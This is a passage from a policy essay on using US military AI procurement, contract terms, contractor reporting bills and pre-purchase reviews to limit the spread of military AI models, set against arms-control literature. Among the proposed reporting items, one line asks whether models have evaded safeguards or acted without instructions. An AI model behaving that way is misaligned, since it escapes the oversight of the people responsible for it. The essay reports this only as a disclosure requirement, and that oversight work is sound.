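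Using export controls in this way could also make them less effective. After Michael's threat, a company that receives an is-informed letter has more reason to suspect that the letter is a pretext and to challenge it in court, even if the danger is real. Commerce would then have to defend its unsettled theory that online access is an export, and a defeat could take away the fastest way it has found to restrict an AI model.

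## Ways to connect buying and control before a crisis, and the case against them

A buyer has the most influence over a supplier just before signing a contract, when the supplier wants the money and officials have often already tested the product. Most proposals for connecting procurement with non-proliferation would use that moment or the months before it. The buyer would set aside money, write stricter contracts, collect reports from suppliers, or hold a formal review with the officials who control exports.

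### Paying for prevention with each requirement

Nelson proposes that each new military requirement should include funding to prevent the technology's spread. An office that asked for a new radar, for example, would also have to budget for keeping the radar's design from rivals.

The Pentagon's critical technologies list left programme offices to pay for protecting what was on it, which gave them good reason to do as little as possible. Separate money that they could spend only on protection would address this by removing the choice between security and a better radar, although they might spend some of it carelessly.

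The proposal works better for requirements pull than for technology push. The photograph company had finished its software before the Army wrote a requirement, so the money would come too late to change the original design. The Army could still pay for better security at the company, or for exclusive rights to a military version. Exclusive rights could be expensive, because the company would charge for the foreign sales it gave up. That money would be wasted if a foreign firm already sold an equally good product, and licensing officials are more likely than Army buyers to know whether one does.

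### Writing security into the contract

Goussac and Boulanin identify two stages of a purchase that are especially useful for carrying out policy commitments. The first is when a military specifies its technical requirements, which it has to write so that it can test them and put them into a contract. Anything it leaves out may be hard to add later. The second is the contract, which settles what the supplier must deliver and prove, and who is responsible for failures. Goussac and Boulanin also want governments to publish their expectations of suppliers, so that start-ups can design to meet them from the beginning.

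Their subject is the lawful and responsible use of military AI, but the same two stages could also include commitments to limit its spread. A specification could require the supplier to keep a military model's weights on separate computers and log everyone who opens them. The contract could let the Army inspect those computers, require prompt notice of a theft, and bar the company from publishing the weights.

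The Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026), by a lawyer at a defence technology company, separates compulsory procurement conditions from desirable ones. To limit the spread of AI models, a ministry could use this distinction to reject any bidder that will not secure its model weights and give extra marks to one that does more than the minimum. Because AI products change when they are updated or retrained, the contract would have to require new checks after any substantial change to a model. According to the article, companies would probably build such standards into their whole product range if several large buyers adopted similar criteria, but procurement cannot replace regulation, which can set uniform and lasting standards.

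A supplier's promise still needs checking, as the ITT case showed. Goussac and Boulanin warn that demanding assurances does not verify them, and recommend that governments keep their own experts or use trusted outside testers.

Even a well-enforced contract binds only the supplier, not a competitor with a similar product or a foreign laboratory that copies a model's abilities by distillation. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports on a proposal for NIST, the US standards agency, to help companies resist such copying. The Army could require a supplier to watch for distillation of the military version, but a foreign laboratory would probably find the public version easier to reach.

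### Bills that would make AI contractors report

In October 2026 two senators, Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed making the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers report on their security. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, describes the 18-page bill. It would give the Defense Secretary 180 days to issue reporting rules for companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more, subject to some further conditions. Those companies would have to tell the Pentagon, among other things:

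- how they protect their models
- who has access to the weights and to training
- whether anyone has stolen, sabotaged or gained unauthorised access to models or data
- whether their models have evaded safeguards or acted without instructions

A company would have to certify at least every 90 days that this information was still accurate and complete. It would have to report a serious incident, such as a theft of weights, within 72 hours of discovering it. It would have to report a significant vulnerability or worrying behaviour by a model within seven days of finding that the problem was significant.

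The bill followed several related proposals. Gillibrand had introduced the US Senate's *S. 4656* (2026) in June. According to PolicyRisk, it would apply incident reporting to both existing and new AI development contracts. The US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), also from June, relies on guidance about insider threats that it explicitly makes voluntary for contractors. PYMNTS describes a separate House bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, under which reports of dangerous incidents would go to the Commerce Department.

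| Proposal | What AI companies would have to do | Who would receive the reports |
|---|---|---|
| S. 4656 | Report certain incidents within 72 hours or seven days, including whether anyone accessed or altered weights | Pentagon, which would notify the armed services committees |
| House amendment | Nothing compulsory | No company reports required |
| Banks–Gillibrand bill | Report on security, certify the information every 90 days, and report incidents within 72 hours or seven days | Pentagon |
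| AI Incident Reporting Act | Report certain dangerous incidents within seven days | Commerce, which would tell Congress about the most serious within 48 hours |

If Congress passed both reporting systems, the Pentagon and Commerce could receive separate reports of the same event. They would be coordinating only if one acted on a report the other had received, for example if Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reconsidered a licence because of a theft reported to the Pentagon. The House amendment lists whom the Defense Secretary may consult, including contractors and counterintelligence officials, but names no export-control office.

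The 72-hour deadline starts when the company discovers a theft, perhaps months after the thief copied the weights. The regular reports on access are more useful for prevention. If they showed that too many employees could copy a model, the Pentagon could ask the company to change this before anyone stole it.

The $100 million threshold spares small firms the paperwork but leaves them out of the system. In 2025 the Pentagon signed AI contracts with four companies, each worth up to $200 million. Those contracts could pass the threshold if the rules count a contract's maximum value. The photograph company's contract would probably fall below the threshold, although a firm of sixty people may be easier to steal from than a large laboratory.

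Reporting on insiders could lead companies to avoid foreign researchers. In Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*, Banks connects a similar provision in the annual defence bill with Chinese nationals who work at American AI companies. Companies that avoided foreign researchers could lose some of the expertise that made the Pentagon want their products.

### A joint review before purchase

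A joint review would go further than reporting, because buyers and export-control officials would assess a purchase together before the Army signed the contract. The review could borrow from the 2023 spyware order, which makes agencies check a vendor's other customers. It would need a narrower test, though.

Suppose the photograph company offers the Army a new model for $30 million over three years. It would retrain its civilian model on Army pictures to find camouflaged vehicles. Soldiers would run the new version on laptops with no network connection. The company also hopes to sell the new version abroad.

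The Army plans a 60-day field trial. On the first day, its programme office notifies BIS and the Defense Technology Security Administration (DTSA), which reviews export licences for the Pentagon. The two agencies have 30 days to collect information and reply.

| Who | What they contribute |
|---|---|
| Army programme office | What the model is for, which units will rely on it, and where they will keep the weights |
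| Army testers | How much better the military version performs than the civilian one |
| The company | Its customers, resellers and investors, who can copy the weights, past thefts, and plans for foreign sales |
| BIS | Whether export rules cover the model, what licence records show about the buyers, and whether foreign firms sell an equivalent |
| DTSA | What a rival army could do with the model |
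| Intelligence agencies | Who has tried to obtain such software or break into the company |

The reviewers would also need a standard for judging the company's security, and guidance from the National Security Agency could serve as one. ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Senate Bill Seeks Enhanced Protection for Sensitive AI Systems* describes a proposal for the agency to identify weaknesses in advanced AI and issue guidance on preventing foreign theft.

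Imagine that the testers find that the civilian model misses most camouflaged trucks but the retrained military version finds most of them. BIS knows of no foreign product that performs as well, and neither version is on the control list. An intelligence agency reports that a broker for a rival army has approached one of the company's resellers. The Army would not otherwise have known about the broker, and BIS would not have known what the retrained version could do.

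The Army could now pay for the right to veto foreign sales of the military version, while leaving the company free to sell the civilian one to insurers and port authorities. The company could drop the reseller and limit how many employees can copy the military weights. The Army could encrypt the weights on its laptops, since an enemy that captured one might otherwise get the whole model. BIS could propose a narrow export control on the military version before a foreign customer orders it.

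The review could also end with no restrictions. If BIS found three foreign firms selling equally good software, a veto would cost the Army money and the company sales without keeping the technology from anyone.

The Army would have to accept the reviewers' conditions or ask a more senior official to overrule them in writing. Without that requirement, it could file their letter and sign the original contract anyway.

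### Objections to the review

Pentagon leaders would probably object to the delay, since they now expect every review to speed up delivery. They would have some reason to doubt that a 30-day limit would hold, because BIS has badly missed its own deadline for classifying products. The Army could treat silence as consent, as the licensing rules do, but overloaded reviewers might then let risky purchases through without reading the file.

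Reviewing fewer purchases would help more. An ordinary subscription to a publicly available service gives the seller no new military technology to pass on. The Army could limit reviews to purchases in which it supplies military data for training, pays for a military version or receives a copy of the weights. Goussac and Boulanin argue that governments can have both speed and safeguards if they build the safeguards into faster procedures. But they find that governments under acute pressure may knowingly accept weaker governance. In wartime, officials would want an exemption from the review, much as the State Department lifted its production ban on ITT when soldiers needed goggles.

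The risk of abuse is harder to deal with. A review would give the Pentagon a company's customer list and another reason to refuse a contract. After the Pentagon used a supply-chain designation against Anthropic in a dispute over terms of use, a supplier might reasonably suspect that a finding about spread was a pretext. Congress could limit the review to evidence about who might obtain the technology, require written reasons, and let the company appeal to someone outside the buying office. These rules would make a pretext easier to expose, but courts might still defer to the Pentagon on national security, as the D.C. Circuit did in Anthropic's case.

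Officials could also be too lenient, because defence ministries that both buy and license have an interest in their suppliers' exports. BIS would therefore need to keep its own vote in the review. Small companies might also decide that a military contract was not worth the disclosure, which would leave the Army with fewer suppliers and no information about the firms that stayed away.

The threat of losing the sale would also matter less to a large AI developer than to the photograph company, whose survival could depend on $30 million. Vincent reports that in May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to use AI on its classified networks. The Pentagon could therefore move some work from an uncooperative supplier to another, though its difficulty in replacing Claude suggests that this would be slow.

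The Army would have the most influence over a military version that needs the Army's pictures, because the company could not make that version alone. The Army would have much less influence over a general-purpose model that already has a large market. Controlling such models would depend mostly on export rules or wider regulation.

### Whether governments can control the spread of AI

All of these proposals assume that governments can at least slow the spread of AI, or of its military versions. Political scientists have compared 24 technologies that modern states have used as weapons or weapon platforms, and they give reasons to doubt this assumption. They argue that arms control depends partly on how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use, and on how widely armed forces and the economy use it, because inspecting something common can expose many unrelated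 secrets.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to recognise | Agreements face the fewest technical obstacles, as with long-range missiles in the 1970s | Agreements need limits on inspection, as with aircraft and warships |
| Military use hard to recognise | Agreements need intrusive inspection, as with nuclear technology | Agreements mostly fail, as with drones and cyber weapons |

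Rockets show how much it matters whether weapons can be told apart from civilian technology. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze, largely because Soviet space rockets and military missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles were in hardened silos, while space rockets still took off from well-known sites above ground, so the two governments could agree limits without inspections.

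Satellites became harder to control over the same period. By the 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and both countries relied on satellites for many purposes. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

The researchers expect AI to be one of the technologies for which agreements mostly fail. This is an extrapolation, because their 24 cases exclude technologies that only enable a weapon or form part of one. They also do not claim that technology alone decides whether talks succeed.

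Their argument concerns agreements between rivals who fear each other's inspectors. An American company may worry about letting the Army inspect its computers, but it is not exposing secrets to an enemy. The argument therefore weakens the case for an AI arms control treaty more than the case for contract terms or a joint review. It is a bigger problem for export licensing, because an officer who approves software for counting trucks at a port cannot easily tell whether someone later uses it to find military trucks.

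In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Horowitz and Kahn argue more broadly against treating AI like nuclear weapons, citing three differences. AI has uses throughout the economy, while the most important geopolitical use of nuclear fission is in weapons. A nuclear programme needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which governments can withhold, but AI has no equivalent input. And even a crude nuclear bomb changes a country's position in the world, whereas the military value of AI rises gradually with its performance.

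Chips are AI's nearest equivalent to uranium, but Horowitz and Kahn argue that smuggling, better algorithms and Chinese production will erode any control over them. Export controls also encourage customers to find substitutes. They think controls only gain time, and that governments should put more effort into common standards like those that international bodies set for aviation and telecommunications. RAND also compares AI with the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and finds that physical assets pose different governance problems from non-physical ones.

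Horowitz and Kahn's argument is strong against any plan to keep AI permanently within a few countries, but weaker against a plan to delay its spread. If the Army kept the photograph company's military version from a rival for two years, it could use the time to develop better camouflage. A company can also withhold a model that runs only on its own servers, as Anthropic did when it disabled Fable 5. Standards help governments that want to use AI safely, but they would not stop a rival army from using a model to find American trucks.

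### Access without military capability

The spread of a technology may also do less harm than officials fear. Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, divides it into four stages. A new user gains access to the technology, then puts it into production or wide use, then adapts existing systems to use it. Meanwhile, other countries act to limit the effects. A user can fail at any point, often for lack of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and cannot fully write down.

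Montgomery's main example is A.Q. Khan, who took centrifuge plans from Urenco, a European nuclear fuel company, and later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. Urenco had already abandoned the design, and the plans were incomplete. Pakistan needed six years to make its version work, while countries that developed simpler centrifuges themselves took two years on average. Libya did little more than unpack parts. Because the customers used similar parts, American and British intelligence could also track the shipments. Montgomery concludes that the spread of these centrifuges slowed proliferation overall.

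North Korea is a partial exception. It chose a better Pakistani centrifuge design and learned to make the parts itself, but its first nuclear test used plutonium and so did not depend on the centrifuges.

*Double or Nothing?* (Montgomery, 2020) gives a similar account of conventional weapons. China stole large amounts of data on American fighters and had foreign help, but still struggled to match the F-22. To benefit fully from the F-35, even a close ally must adopt many of the American systems that exchange data with it.

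AI models differ from centrifuges in ways that weaken this comparison. A thief who copies a complete set of weights gets a working product without having to manufacture precise metal parts. In one of Montgomery's own examples, American soldiers in the Gulf War taped commercial GPS receivers to their dashboards to navigate the desert. Soldiers could adopt the photograph software almost as easily if it ran on a laptop.

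His argument applies better to the later stages. A rival army would still need drones to take the pictures, radios to pass on the model's results, and units that could act before the trucks moved. Purchase reviewers should therefore ask DTSA which of these a particular rival already has. Montgomery also favours building security into technology early, because governments have fewer options once the technology has spread.

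### Acting early with little knowledge

That advice runs into Collingridge's dilemma, which is that officials have the most power over a technology before they know what harm it will do. Controlling all computer vision in 2018 would have meant that BIS restricted a lot of harmless software. But if BIS waits until a rival army uses the photograph software in battle, a new licence requirement will not recover copies already in circulation.

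A purchase can ease the dilemma for a military version. The Army can learn from its trial what the product can do in war while few people outside the company have it and the seller still wants the contract. A purchase helps less with a general-purpose model, which may have millions of users before the Pentagon signs. By then the developer will also have chosen the model's training data and basic design, and the Lieber Institute article warns that such choices are difficult and costly to reverse.

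A hasty control can last a long time, as it did for American commercial satellites. After launch failures in China in the 1990s, investigators examined whether two American manufacturers, Loral and Hughes, had given Chinese engineers advice that could also improve missiles. Congress responded with a law that moved commercial communications satellites from the Commerce Department's control to the State Department's munitions list in March 1999.

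The worry was mainly about help with rockets, but the law applied weapons rules to satellites and many of their parts. A European manufacturer began offering satellites without controlled American parts, and Chinese rockets launched some of them. American companies complained of lost sales, though foreign competition would probably have grown anyway.

In 2012 the Defense and State departments told Congress that most communications satellites could safely return to Commerce's list. Officials could not move them back on their own because Congress had required by law that they stay on the munitions list. Congress restored the President's power to move them in January 2013, and many satellites and parts returned to Commerce's control in 2014. The ban on exporting them to China remained.

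Congress wrote the satellite rule after a scandal but still did not know enough to make the control narrow. Pentagon buyers could have explained which parts makers the armed forces also depended on, and export officials could have said which parts foreign firms already made. An expiry date, like the one on the 2020 control on geospatial software, would also have forced Congress to re-examine the evidence. The Army could set an expiry date for its veto over the photograph company's foreign sales, and pay to renew the veto only if no foreign firm had caught up.
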